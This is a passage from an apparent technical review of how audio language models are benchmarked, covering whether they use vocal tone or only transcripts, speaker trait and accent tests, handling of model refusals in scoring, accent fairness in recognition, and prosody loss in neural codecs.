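S may be too high if a model handles synthetic speech poorly, and H depends on how well a model combines text with sound. When both are clearly positive, the model is probably using the voice. Peng and colleagues also ran every question with no recording or transcript, which identifies questions that can be answered from the options alone.

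Models can also use the words as a shortcut in tests of prosody. One Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2 task asks about the stress in a recording, but its answer key gives the dictionary stress of single words. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92.5% of 40 items correctly from the transcript alone, and Peng and colleagues dropped the task.

### LISTEN

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines all four controls in one benchmark, LISTEN, which has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about clips that average 3.5 seconds.

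| Condition | Questions | Source corpora | Correct answer for the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 3,428 | CREMA-D, ESD, TESS, SAVEE, RAVDESS | The emotion in the actor's voice |
| Matched emotion | 3,155 | IEMOCAP, CMU-MOSEI, OMG-Emotion, MSP-Podcast, MELD | The corpus label |
| Mismatched emotion | 381 | MUStARD++, sarcasm from television | The emotion behind the sarcasm |
| Wordless sounds | 975 | IEMOCAP | The corpus label |

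Each question offers five to ten emotions in random order. In the first three conditions, a model answers from the transcript alone, from the recording alone, and from both. The correct answer from the transcript is always "neutral" for the neutral sentences, and is the emotion of the literal words for the sarcastic ones.

Chen, Guo and colleagues tested six models and gave recordings to all except Qwen3-Instruct, which accepts only text. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

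| Model | Neutral text, recording | Matched, transcript | Matched, recording | Mismatched, recording | Wordless sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 36.6 | 30.7 | 35.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 38.7 | 42.4 | 37.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 22.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |
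| Always the commonest label | 16.9 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

When the words and the voice agreed, models scored at most five points higher with the recording than with the transcript, and both Gemini models scored lower. On sarcasm and wordless sounds, no model given the recording did better than a system that always gives the most common label. Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that the models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen".

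The clearest evidence for this comes from giving Qwen2.5-Omni the transcript of a neutral sentence along with the recording. Its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, and the share of angry clips it called neutral rose from 48% to 76%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose from 34.9% to 41.7%, and it called fewer angry clips neutral.

### A baseline for models that mostly answer "neutral"

A model that favours one answer will get some questions right by luck, and more of them if that answer is common. Chen, Guo and colleagues estimate this luck with the prediction-marginal baseline:

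E[Acc] = Σ p_i q_i

Here p_i is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and q_i is the share of clips for which emotion i is correct. The result is the expected accuracy if someone shuffled the model's answers at random among the clips. Suppose a test has four emotions and the model answers "neutral" 80% of the time.

| | Neutral | Angry | Sad | Happy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
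| Share of clips, q | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Share of answers, p | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| p × q | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

If this model scores 42%, it is 17 points above the 25% expected from uniform guessing but only 6 points above its own baseline. A model that also scores 42% but gives each answer equally often has a baseline of 25%, so all 17 points reflect a link between its answers and the clips.

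One high score in LISTEN is worthless as evidence because it only matches the baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% on the transcripts of neutral sentences, but the correct answer there is always "neutral", so the baseline is also 96.6%, and a program that always answered "neutral" would score 100%.

The baseline also changes how to interpret the results on wordless sounds. Qwen2.5-Omni scores 22.7%, which is 11 points above its own baseline of 11.4%, so its answers do depend on the sound. But they are wrong so often that always guessing the most common label would score 10 points higher. The model's own baseline is the fairer measure of whether it uses the recording, because a model that has never seen the test has no information about which label is most common. To judge whether the answers are useful, it is fairer to compare them with always guessing that label.

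### Whether LISTEN shows that models only transcribe

A model that only transcribed speech would score close to its baseline on sentences with neutral wording. Given only the recording, four of the five models beat their baselines by 15 to 23 points, and Baichuan-Omni did so by 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 40% of the angry clips "anger" and almost none of the neutral ones. The older Qwen2-Audio's high score on RAVDESS in Dynamic-SUPERB also suggests that models use the voice, because the wording of those sentences doesn't reveal the emotion. LISTEN therefore supports the weaker conclusion that the models of 2025 used the voice, but poorly.

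The conflict test is the least reliable part of LISTEN. All of its material is television sarcasm. Most of the scores from recordings are multiples of 1/179, so each model probably received about 180 clips. With that many clips, the margin of error at 39% accuracy is about ±7 points, far more than the gaps between the models. The wording can also reveal the sarcasm, as in a complaint about a party that ends "hearing about that never gets old!" When given the recording, the models often answered "ridicule" or "frustration", so they seem to have noticed the conflict without identifying the particular emotion.

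In the matched condition, Chen, Guo and colleagues relied on each corpus's metadata to establish that the words and the voice agree. The correct answer for a transcript is the label of the whole clip. For "What the hell is this?" that label is "frustration", though "anger" would be just as reasonable from the words alone. A text score of 38.8% is therefore a poor measure of how well Gemini 2.5 Pro reads emotion in text, and we can conclude little from its closeness to the audio score.

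The number of answer options varies between corpora, which makes differences in accuracy between conditions hard to interpret. Chen, Guo and colleagues also give the accuracy of uniform guessing in the matched condition as 6.7%, or one in fifteen, but with five to ten options it should be between 10% and 20%.

One published example suggests that scores in the wordless condition are too low. The clip contains only laughter, but the question asks about "the literal meaning of this statement". The model answered "happiness" and lost the point because the label was "excitement", which SUPERB counts as happy. LISTEN has no human scores, so nobody knows how well people would do on these clips.

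### Voice and words in conflict

Several later tests have more conflict items and separate the two cues more cleanly. *CREMA-ASIS*, from *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2026), is the most useful because it scores the voice and the words separately. Its clips are sentences from Reddit comments, spoken by a speech synthesiser in the manner of CREMA-D recordings, so "I appreciate that" can sound angry. For each of the 5,879 test clips, a model must choose one of five emotions for the voice and one of three sentiments for the words.

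Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 identified the sentiment of the words 67 to 78% of the time, but the emotion in the voice only 36 to 43% of the time. When the voice was angry and the words were negative, they got both labels right for 74 to 88% of clips. When the voice was angry but the words were positive, Qwen2-Audio got both right for 2% of clips, Kimi-Audio for 27% and Audio Flamingo 3 for 44%. When the voice was sad and the words were positive, none of the three got both right for more than 2% of clips.

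CREMA-ASIS also includes a human comparison, which LISTEN lacks. Three listeners rated 150 clips, and their majority vote matched the intended emotion for 64.6% of them. Two of the three were co-authors of the paper, although they did not see the labels. The models are clearly worse than people at recognizing emotion from the voice, but 100% accuracy would be an unrealistic target.

Other teams found the same weakness. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, described below, tests six models on emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) uses sentences such as "I am sad" spoken in a happy voice. Chen, Ho and colleagues report that it also found that words dominate. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) reused LISTEN and gave Qwen2.5 a neutral recording for comparison, which should make the task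 easier. The model's accuracy was 28.2%, below the 34.0% in the original test.

Words that conflict with the speaker's tone can also mislead encoders, so tests of encoders need the same controls. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) tested eight kinds of emotion recogniser, including ones built on HuBERT and WavLM. Most did well on three established corpora, including MELD and RAVDESS, but lost accuracy on a new benchmark in which tone and words conflict. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) presents a similar benchmark in Chinese where, for example, a speaker's hateful words during a breakup hide a different feeling.

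Researchers built these conflicts on purpose, and strong conflict may be rare in ordinary speech. Jing and Laban measured naturally occurring conflict in three corpora. They rated the words and the voice of each utterance for valence, arousal and dominance and computed the distance between the two ratings. When gpt-audio-1.5 had the recording, an increase of one standard deviation in this distance raised its odds of an error by 15 to 25%. The effect was not significant for two other models, and it partly depended on which program rated the emotion in the voice. Conflict is a modest source of errors in these corpora, and a model that fails a conflict test may still do well on everyday speech.

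### Current models

The most recent comparison shows a wide gap between models. Peng and colleagues measured recording gains for 19 models with downloadable weights and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 92 tasks from six suites. They sorted most tasks by the kind of evidence each one requires. "Attribute" tasks concern the recording as a whole, such as emotion, gender, accent or background noise. "Structure" tasks concern patterns within it, such as stress, pauses and intonation.

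| | Attribute accuracy (%) | S | H | Structure accuracy (%) | S | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 open models | 46.7 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 33.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni, the best open model | 59.9 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 49.8 | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3 | 27.7 | 23.8 | 75.4 | 26.4 | 22.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gains more than 20 points from the recording by either measure, so the claim that models transcribe without listening is plainly wrong for it. Still, it reaches 47.6% on attribute tasks from synthetic readings, without the original voice. The claim is close to right for the average open model on structure tasks, where the gain is about 3 points. On tasks that need only the words, the gains for both Gemini and the open-model average were between −0.3 and 1.2 points, as expected if the measures work.

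A small gain can mean that a model never captured the emotion or that it captured it and did not use it. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tried to separate the two in four open models. They compared each model's answers from the recording with its answers from the transcript alone and from a transcript with a note describing the tone:

recovery = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

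If a model scores 40% from the transcript, 90% with the note and 60% from the recording, it recovers 20 of the 50 points that the note adds, or 40%. Peng and Nuchged also checked whether the correct category was readable in the model's late layers. It was readable in 8 of 11 combinations of model and corpus, yet in 7 of the 11 the model's answers were less accurate than with the note. Phi-4 was an exception, because its encoder lost much of the emotional information before it reached the language model.

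*Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) finds that part of the loss occurs at the output, when the model fails to convert information still present in its last layer into the right answer letter. A multiple-choice score may therefore underestimate what a model has captured.

Failure to use a recognised cue has practical consequences when a model takes actions. In Mangla (2026), *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, a caller tells a debt collector that forty dollars is all they have until Friday. If the caller is calm, the agent should take the payment, and if the caller is sobbing, it should start a hardship review. Mangla built 183 such scenarios and tested 28 systems in September 2026. For the 23 that also accept text, the test was

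(score on the recording − score on the exact transcript) − (the same difference for a cascade)

Subtracting the cascade's difference removes the effect of transcription errors. A system passes if the result is significantly above zero, and 11 of the 23 passed.

The four leading systems recognised the cues about as often as volunteers did, but often did not act on them. They followed the words alone in 6% of cases where they had recognised panic or another acute alarm, and in 52% where they had recognised a quieter state such as confusion or resignation. Mangla estimates that, on a scale from 0 to 1, perfect recognition would raise their scores by 0.04 and perfect decisions would raise them by 0.28. Part of the problem is that the systems were not told how to respond to the cues. When the scenario spelled this out, 18 of the 23 systems did better than the words alone would allow, compared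 with 1 when it did not.

Most of Mangla's recordings are synthetic, and nobody listened to most of them before the test. An automatic judge approved those clips, but it agreed with people on only a third of the 61 clips on which Mangla compared the two. Some cues may therefore have been inaudible, so a missed cue may not be a system error.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to describe the voice in the prompt. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* reports that adding measured acoustic features to the prompt raised LISTEN scores in most settings, especially when the models also had the transcript. Changing a model's internal signals without training has been less successful. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tried amplifying the audio signal and copying activations between layers, but neither restored answers based on the voice. The copying method also failed on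 the task other researchers had designed it for, so its failure here does not explain why the models ignore the voice.

Training helps more. Peng and colleagues trained small add-on weights in selected layers of Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 219 hours of audio. To protect the models' understanding of words, they added 16,000 questions about content and penalised any change in the answers:

L = L_CE + λ KL(p_base ‖ p_θ)

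L_CE is the ordinary training error on questions about the voice. KL measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities, p_θ, have moved from the original model's, p_base, on the content questions. The weight λ was 16.

Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 69.5% on attribute tasks and from 34.0% to 78.4% on structure tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.4%. Accuracy on words stayed within a point of the original, but without the penalty it fell by 5.6 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and by 10.5 in Gemma.

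These gains may not carry over to conversation. The training questions used the same formats as 34 of the test tasks, but not the same recordings. Seven tasks on emotion and sarcasm in conversation had no matching training questions. On those seven, Gemma's accuracy fell by 4.1 points and Qwen2.5-Omni's rose by 4.3. These seven tasks matter more than the headline gain to a buyer who wants to detect annoyed callers.

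Chen, Ho and colleagues got a similar result. Fine-tuning on CREMA-ASIS raised their three models' accuracy at identifying the emotion in the voice by 32 to 43 points, to between 75% and 78%. Human listeners scored 64.6%, so the models may have learned features of the synthetic voices that people do not use. On MELD, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 improved by only 1 to 2 points. On 1,123 clips from LISTEN, Qwen2-Audio improved by 5.5 points and Audio Flamingo 3 by 1.3, while Kimi-Audio lost 3.5.

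The researchers suggest that Kimi-Audio's original LISTEN score was high because its developers had trained it on RAVDESS, SAVEE and IEMOCAP, three of LISTEN's source corpora. A control for the lexical shortcut cannot detect this overlap between the training data and the benchmark's sources.

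## Testing speaker traits and accent

A bank's phone system may need to confirm that a caller is the account holder, notice that a caller is a child, and understand Scottish and American customers equally well. Suites often group these abilities under "speaker", but a good score on one is only weak evidence of good performance on the others.

### Identity, traits and accent

SUPERB's three speaker tasks (identification, verification and diarization) all concern identity. In identification, the same people appear in the training and test recordings, because a head can only identify speakers it was trained on. A test of age has to use different people in the two sets, because a head that has learned that a certain voice belongs to a 45-year-old can give the right answer for that voice without estimating age.

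SUPERB includes accent only as a disturbance in the slot-filling task. Yang and colleagues used US voices for training and kept them out of the test set, so the score doesn't show how much an unfamiliar accent lowers performance.

Trait classifiers give a better idea of how distinct these abilities are. *Vox-Profile* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on top of several speech models, using more than 15 public datasets of English speech. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

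| Speech model | Sex (2 groups) | Age (3 groups) | Broad accent (3 groups) | Narrow accent (16 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 96.9 | 59.3 | 74.6 | 42.3 |
| HuBERT Large | 96.7 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 49.1 |
| WavLM Large | 97.7 | 67.6 | 92.9 | 65.7 |
| Whisper Tiny | 94.3 | 58.1 | 89.1 | 54.1 |
| Whisper Large | 98.0 | 69.5 | 92.8 | 75.8 |

ECAPA-TDNN, the speaker verification network, matches HuBERT Large on sex and age, but on accent it scores 12 to 15 points lower than even Whisper Tiny, a very small speech recogniser. This is probably because much of an accent is in the vowels and consonants, which a recogniser has to represent in detail. By the same reasoning, data2vec's loss of speaker information doesn't show whether it would recognise accents.

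HuBERT Large and WavLM Large score almost the same on SUPERB's phoneme and emotion tests, but WavLM leads by almost 17 points on narrow accents. This gap doesn't show up in either SUPERB score.

Classifying a speaker's sex is close to solved for adult voices. Classifying age is much harder, and accuracy overstates how well the classifiers do it, because more than half of the training recordings come from people aged 30 to 60 and a classifier that favours that group will often be right. Macro-F1, which is more informative here, runs from 0.47 to 0.64, whereas a classifier that always gave the same answer could not exceed 0.33 with three age groups.

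Other researchers already use these classifiers as measuring tools. In *Accent Vector*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) use the narrow-accent classifier to judge whether synthetic speech has the intended accent. That classifier mislabels about a quarter of its own test recordings, so their scores include some of its error.

### Building a trait or accent test

The label for a speaker trait should come from the speaker or from a reliable record. If an age label is a listener's guess, the test only measures agreement with that listener. *SEA-SpeechBench* uses only the age, gender and speaker labels that came with each source corpus and does not fill in missing ones.

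Nationality is a poor substitute for accent, since a French citizen can speak like a Londoner. Feng and colleagues also dropped recordings labelled only "British", which could mean Scottish, Welsh or any English region. They grouped many non-native accents by the family of the speaker's first language, such as Slavic or Romance, because speakers of related languages tend to have similar accents in English.

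Age groups also need a justification. Vox-Profile groups speakers as under 30, 30 to 60 and over 60, on the grounds that adult voices change little until about 60 and that listeners judge age in broad bands. SEA-SpeechBench uses 10 to 19, 20 to 59 and 60 to 100. A 25-year-old belongs to the youngest group in Vox-Profile but the middle group in SEA-SpeechBench, so the two benchmarks' age scores are not comparable.

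Neither scheme suits a product that must recognise young children. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested speech language models on recordings of 278 American children aged 5 to 11. On scripted clips from 28 of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimates rose with the children's true ages (a correlation of 0.54) but were off by 1.5 years on average. Answering "seven" every time would have given an average error of 1.1 years. A trait score should therefore be compared with the best constant answer as well as with random guessing.

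No speaker should appear in both training and test data. For most accent corpora without a standard split, Feng and colleagues assigned 60% of the speakers to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing. Margins of error should come from resampling speakers, as in tests of emotion.

Recording conditions are harder to control. Vox-Profile merges 11 accent corpora, some of which contain only one group. The British Isles corpus has no American voices, and everyone in the Hispanic-English corpus is a native Spanish speaker. A classifier can therefore raise its score by recognising the microphone or the room. The accent classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 on the British Isles corpus, which was in the training mix, but only 0.42 on VCTK, which was not. The two corpora also differ in their accents, so recording conditions may explain only part of the drop, but the drop is still a good reason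 to keep one whole corpus for testing or to choose sources that each contain every group.

A speaker's words can reveal their origin directly ("I grew up in Leeds") or through vocabulary. The cleanest way to prevent this is to have all groups read the same sentences. Where that is impossible, testing the model on transcripts alone shows how much the words contribute. Stewart and colleagues made this comparison for age with 30-second recordings of 250 children aged about 8 to 11. Given only the transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each answered more than half the time that the speaker was over 13. Given the recordings, they made this mistake 11.6% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. A cascade would therefore have misjudged these children's ages much more often.

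### Accent questions from Common Voice

*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* tests TextPro-SLM, a model that receives a transcript and a compact description of how the words sounded. The encoder, a modified Whisper, attaches a vector to each piece of text. The team trained it to rebuild the original sound from the text and the vectors, which encourages the vectors to retain information about the voice. The standard version averages the vectors into one and places it before the transcript. A second version, marked 5:1, inserts one vector for every five pieces of text.

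The team's accent test uses recordings from the English test set of Common Voice, in which volunteers read prepared sentences and describe their own accents. The four answer options are United States, England, India and South Asia, and Europe.

The test's self-reported labels and set sentences are strengths, but its categories are weaker. "Europe" merges 17 self-descriptions, including French, Russian, Icelandic and Finnish, which have no common accent. The test also marks "Europe" wrong for a Londoner, although England is in Europe. Three of the groups have 309 or 310 recordings and the fourth has 71, so a model that always gives the same answer can score 31%. Results should be compared with that score rather than the 25% expected from random guessing. TextPro-SLM was trained on 319 hours of Common Voice recordings with age labels, so anyone reusing the test should confirm that none of those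 speakers appears in it.

The table shows the accent results beside AIR-Bench scores for emotion, gender and age. The gap (smaller is better) is a text model's accuracy on written questions minus the accuracy of the speech model built on it on the same questions spoken aloud, averaged over six question sets on general knowledge and common sense.

| Model | Gap (points) | Emotion (%) | Gender (%) | Age (%) | Accent (%) |
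|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextPro-SLM 7B | 0.7 | 60.5 | 88.6 | 64.9 | 45.1 |
| TextPro-SLM 7B, 5:1 | 1.1 | 57.7 | 88.8 | 66.7 | 50.2 |
| TextPro-SLM 3B | 2.6 | 58.8 | 80.2 | 63.7 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 3.1 | 54.8 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 3.5 | 61.1 | 75.9 | 60.5 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio 7B | 21.2 | 48.2 | 64.7 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice 9B | 28.4 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 18.7 | 32.4 |
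| DiVA 8B | 36.4 | 30.7 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 32.5 |

Four of the eight models score between 29.0% and 32.5% on accent, about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. Three of the others score around 45% and are effectively tied, since the margin of error with 1,000 questions is about ±3 points.

Across the eight models, those with a smaller gap tend to have higher voice scores, with rank correlations of 0.71 for emotion, 0.81 for gender, 0.88 for age and 0.67 for accent. Much of this correlation comes from three models that do poorly on nearly everything. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.5 for accent and −0.1 for emotion, but five models are too few to make either figure reliable, and three of them are versions of one system.

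Comparisons between similar models are more informative. Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio have almost the same gap, yet Kimi-Audio leads by 6 points on emotion and 16 on age, while Qwen2.5-Omni leads by 14 on both gender and accent. The 7B version of TextPro-SLM scores 8 points higher than the 3B version on both spoken questions and gender, but no higher on accent. Taking TextPro-SLM's voice information from a different part of Whisper changed accuracy on spoken questions by less than a point, but raised gender accuracy from 88.6% to 93.2% and lowered accent accuracy from 45.1% to 42.8%.

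A cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B has a gap of 4.3 points, smaller than those of three speech models in the table, although its language model has no access to the voice. A small gap is evidence that a model understands spoken words, but a buyer who cares about accent or age has to check those scores separately.

GLM-4-Voice scored 23.9% on gender, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Many of its replies were probably not usable answers.

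### When a model declines to answer

Some models decline questions about the speaker by design. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, tested an October 2024 version of GPT-4o on Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2. The model refused nearly every question about a speaker's age or gender. It refused most questions in one speaker verification task but answered those in an equivalent task, and the researchers suspect this was because the instructions were worded differently. It answered questions about accent, and did better on them than the cascade and most other models.

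The benchmark counts a refusal to classify as a wrong answer. On three tasks of detecting fake audio, which GPT-4o almost always refused, its accuracy was between 0% and 1.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. Lin and colleagues therefore reported a refusal rate beside the scores. They measured it once by searching the replies for words such as "sorry" and once by having Llama 3.1 8B classify each reply. Llama misclassified many ordinary answers in transcription tasks as refusals, and the word search missed cases in which GPT-4o wrote out a song's lyrics instead of rating the singing.

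GPT-4o treats gender and accent differently, in line with OpenAI's policy. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) separates inferences that audio alone could not support, such as a speaker's intelligence, from those it plausibly could, such as accent. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to make the unsupported inferences and to hedge the plausible ones, for example by saying that someone sounds British "based on the audio". Gender is among the traits the model refuses to infer. In *The Model Hears You* (2025), GPT-4o refused every direct question about gender, across 43 synthetic voices and three prompts.

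Vox-Profile's classifiers score 94 to 98% on sex, but they predict a two-way label in a dataset, and a voice cannot establish how a person identifies. Feng and colleagues also caution that the acoustic cues do not always fit two categories, particularly for young children and people with atypical voices.

There are good reasons to decline to infer traits from a voice. Callers have not agreed to let a company infer their age or origin, and automatic inference makes surveillance cheaper. The system card also warns that people with different voices may get unequal service. A wrong guess can do harm too, for example when a school disciplines a student because of it. The licence for most Vox-Profile models forbids using them to infer legally protected characteristics, and Feng and colleagues advise against using them to profile individuals or decide eligibility.

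Measuring the ability is still worthwhile, because a model that refuses to guess a speaker's traits may be able to do so. A developer who wants to keep a model from profiling people needs to know what it can infer. Age also matters because US law gives extra protection to children under 13, and major developers now estimate users' ages to decide which safeguards apply. The error rates Stewart and colleagues found are far too high for this purpose. On six-second clips of children aged about 8 to 11, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the speaker was over 13 in 15.5% of cases, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni did so in 29.7%.

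A test score can depend more on how the tester counts missing answers than on the model. On the same clips, GPT-4o gave a usable answer in only about 260 of 750 attempts, and about 110 of those answers were wrong.

| Treatment of missing answers | Share of attempts that put a child over 13 (%) |
|---|---|
| Left out | 42.5 |
| Counted as "child", as in a cautious product | 14.7 |
| Counted as "adult", as in a permissive product | 80.1 |

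Most of these answers were missing because the service had rejected requests that exceeded its rate limit, not because the model had refused to answer. After OpenAI retired this version of GPT-4o in May 2026, its successor, gpt-audio, refused the yes-or-no age questions in all 924 attempts. When asked for an estimate instead, it sometimes requested the recording that the researchers had just sent, so the sound may never have reached it.

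A technical fault can look like a confident wrong answer. One version of Google's software for sending audio to Gemini garbled the recordings. The model reported no problem and estimated the ages of a group of children at 36.8 years on average, when their actual average was 7.4. It therefore helps to send a few recordings with obvious answers before testing and check that the model's replies describe them correctly.

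A report can distinguish these cases with four figures. For example, a model might receive 1,000 questions, refuse 700, return nothing usable for 50 because of technical faults, and answer 250, 200 of them correctly.

| Figure | Calculation | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 700 / 1,000 | 70 |
| Technical failure rate | 50 / 1,000 | 5 |
| Accuracy when the model answers | 200 / 250 | 80 |
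| Accuracy with refusals counted as wrong | 200 / 950 | 21 |

When a model refuses some questions, its accuracy on those it answers describes its ability, and its score on all the questions describes its usefulness. On SEA-SpeechBench's task of deciding whether two clips share a speaker, GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the questions and answered all the others correctly, yet its macro-F1 was 14.5. The low score mostly reflects a policy of refusing rather than an inability to do the task. But perfect accuracy on a tenth of the questions doesn't prove perfect ability, because the model may have answered only the easy ones. To compare two models, a tester should use the questions that both answered.

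### Equal performance across accents

A model can name a speaker's accent and still misunderstand what the speaker says, so checking whether it performs equally well across accents requires a different test. The tester runs an ordinary task, such as transcription, separately for each accent and compares the results. The tester doesn't need to ask the model about accents but does need to know which accent group each recording belongs to.

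*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports word error rates by accent on Common Voice. Results for two versions of Whisper show why an average across accents is not enough.

| Recogniser | US | England | Canada | Australia | African | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium (%) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| Whisper large-v3 (%) | 7.5 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 19.0 |

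The large model makes fewer errors than the medium model for four groups, but more for the two groups that already had the highest error rates. The highest error rate is about three times the lowest for the medium model and more than five times for the large one. On a test set of mostly American and English voices, the large model would look like an improvement. Common Voice speakers read different sentences on their own equipment, so some of the differences between groups may not be due to accent. This matters less when comparing the two models, because both transcribed the same recordings.

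*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested speech recognisers on call-centre conversations in 14 English accents. For several recognisers, the word error rates for the best and worst accents differed by more than 10 percentage points. Singaporean, Chinese, Scottish and Indian accents were consistently among the harder accents to recognise. The size of the difference was unrelated to a recogniser's average accuracy, so someone choosing a recogniser for customers in Glasgow or Singapore cannot rely on the average.

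Speech language models also perform worse on some accents. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered spoken comprehension questions correctly 93.8% of the time for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones, so its error rate nearly doubled. The responses changed with the voice even when the text and speaking style were identical, so differences in wording cannot explain the change.

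When a corpus has no accent labels, a trait classifier can supply them. Feng and colleagues grouped VCTK recordings by predicted accent and by true accent, and both groupings showed the lowest word error rates for North American speakers. They kept only predictions with a probability of at least 0.7, which makes the groups more reliable but probably removes many people with mild or mixed accents. The method therefore gives little evidence of how well a recogniser works for those people.

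## Testing the voice a model produces

The tests so far cover only what a model takes from a recording, but voice assistants also answer in speech. Suppose a caller, close to tears, reports that a hotel has lost a booking. To reply well, the model has to recognise the distress, choose a suitable tone, such as calm sympathy, and speak in it. An emotion recognition test covers only the first step.

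Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025), in *Style Amnesia*, found that a speech model can lose a speaking style it was told to keep, even when it can still restate the instruction. They told five speech language models to keep one style, such as a sad tone or an Indian accent, through a conversation, and scored four replies in each. When asked, GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, could restate the instruction to sound sad in every later turn. When it wasn't asked, the share of its replies that sounded sad fell by 65 percentage points on average after the first turn. Asking it to restate the instruction reduced the drop to 30 points.

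SUPERB-SG has three tasks that produce sound, but none tests whether the tone is fitting. Tsai and colleagues score voice conversion by how closely the sound resembles the target speaker's, how many words a speech recogniser gets wrong, and how often a speaker verification system accepts the result as the target speaker. A system that flattened every sentence's intonation could still do well on the last two measures. For speech separation and noise removal, the metrics measure how clean the recovered recording is. The model doesn't have to choose a tone in these tasks because the original recording already has one.

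### What speech loses when it becomes tokens

Many models that generate speech represent sound as tokens from a neural codec, which compresses sound into a short code and rebuilds the sound from it. The codec's encoder turns each brief stretch of sound into a vector, and a quantiser replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. Each additional codebook approximates the error left by the ones before it. Choosing one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so a codec that encodes 75 stretches per second with two codebooks of that size uses 1.5 kbps. If the quantiser removes a tremor in the voice, a language model that receives only the tokens cannot recover it.

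The first codebook of a neural audio codec may hold little of the prosody. Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026), in *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, studied the codec behind the conversational model Moshi. They changed the pitch, duration and final-syllable pitch glide of English recordings step by step and looked at the resulting tokens. The first of the eight codebooks mattered most and followed the speech sounds, while the others correlated moderately with prosody. A system that kept only the first codebook would therefore probably preserve the words and lose much of the tone. Other systems make tokens by clustering the vectors of a self-supervised encoder. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, point out that developers usually choose the encoder and the number of clusters by rule of thumb, with little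 evidence about how either affects prosody.

Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Codec-SUPERB*, measure the loss as follows.

1. Run recognisers on the original recordings. Whisper transcribes the words, ECAPA-TDNN verifies the speaker, and WavLM Large with a SUPERB-style linear head, trained on IEMOCAP, identifies the emotion.
2. Encode each recording with the codec and rebuild the sound from the tokens.
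3. Run the same recognisers on the rebuilt recordings and compare the scores.

The table shows the results for the codec EnCodec.

| Recording | Word error rate (%) | Speaker verification, equal error rate (%) | Emotion accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 0.86 | 69.84 |
| Rebuilt, 24 kbps | 3.17 | 3.15 | 68.26 |
| Rebuilt, 6 kbps | 3.49 | 4.28 | 66.18 |
| Rebuilt, 3 kbps | 4.34 | 6.85 | 63.54 |
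| Rebuilt, 1.5 kbps | 9.21 | 13.88 | 58.84 |

At 1.5 kbps, emotion accuracy falls by 11 points and the speaker error rate is 16 times as high. Wu and colleagues conclude that a codec can retain emotion even at a very low bitrate. That is somewhat generous, because the classifier loses more than a quarter of its advantage over always answering "neutral", and the words in IEMOCAP also reveal some of the emotion. However, the classifier was trained on clean recordings, so distortion from the codec may cause errors even where the emotion is still audible.

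Some of the paper's emotion scores look like a copying error. Four versions of another codec, FunCodec, have exactly the same emotion accuracies, in the same order, as four versions of EnCodec. A tester choosing FunCodec should remeasure its emotion loss.

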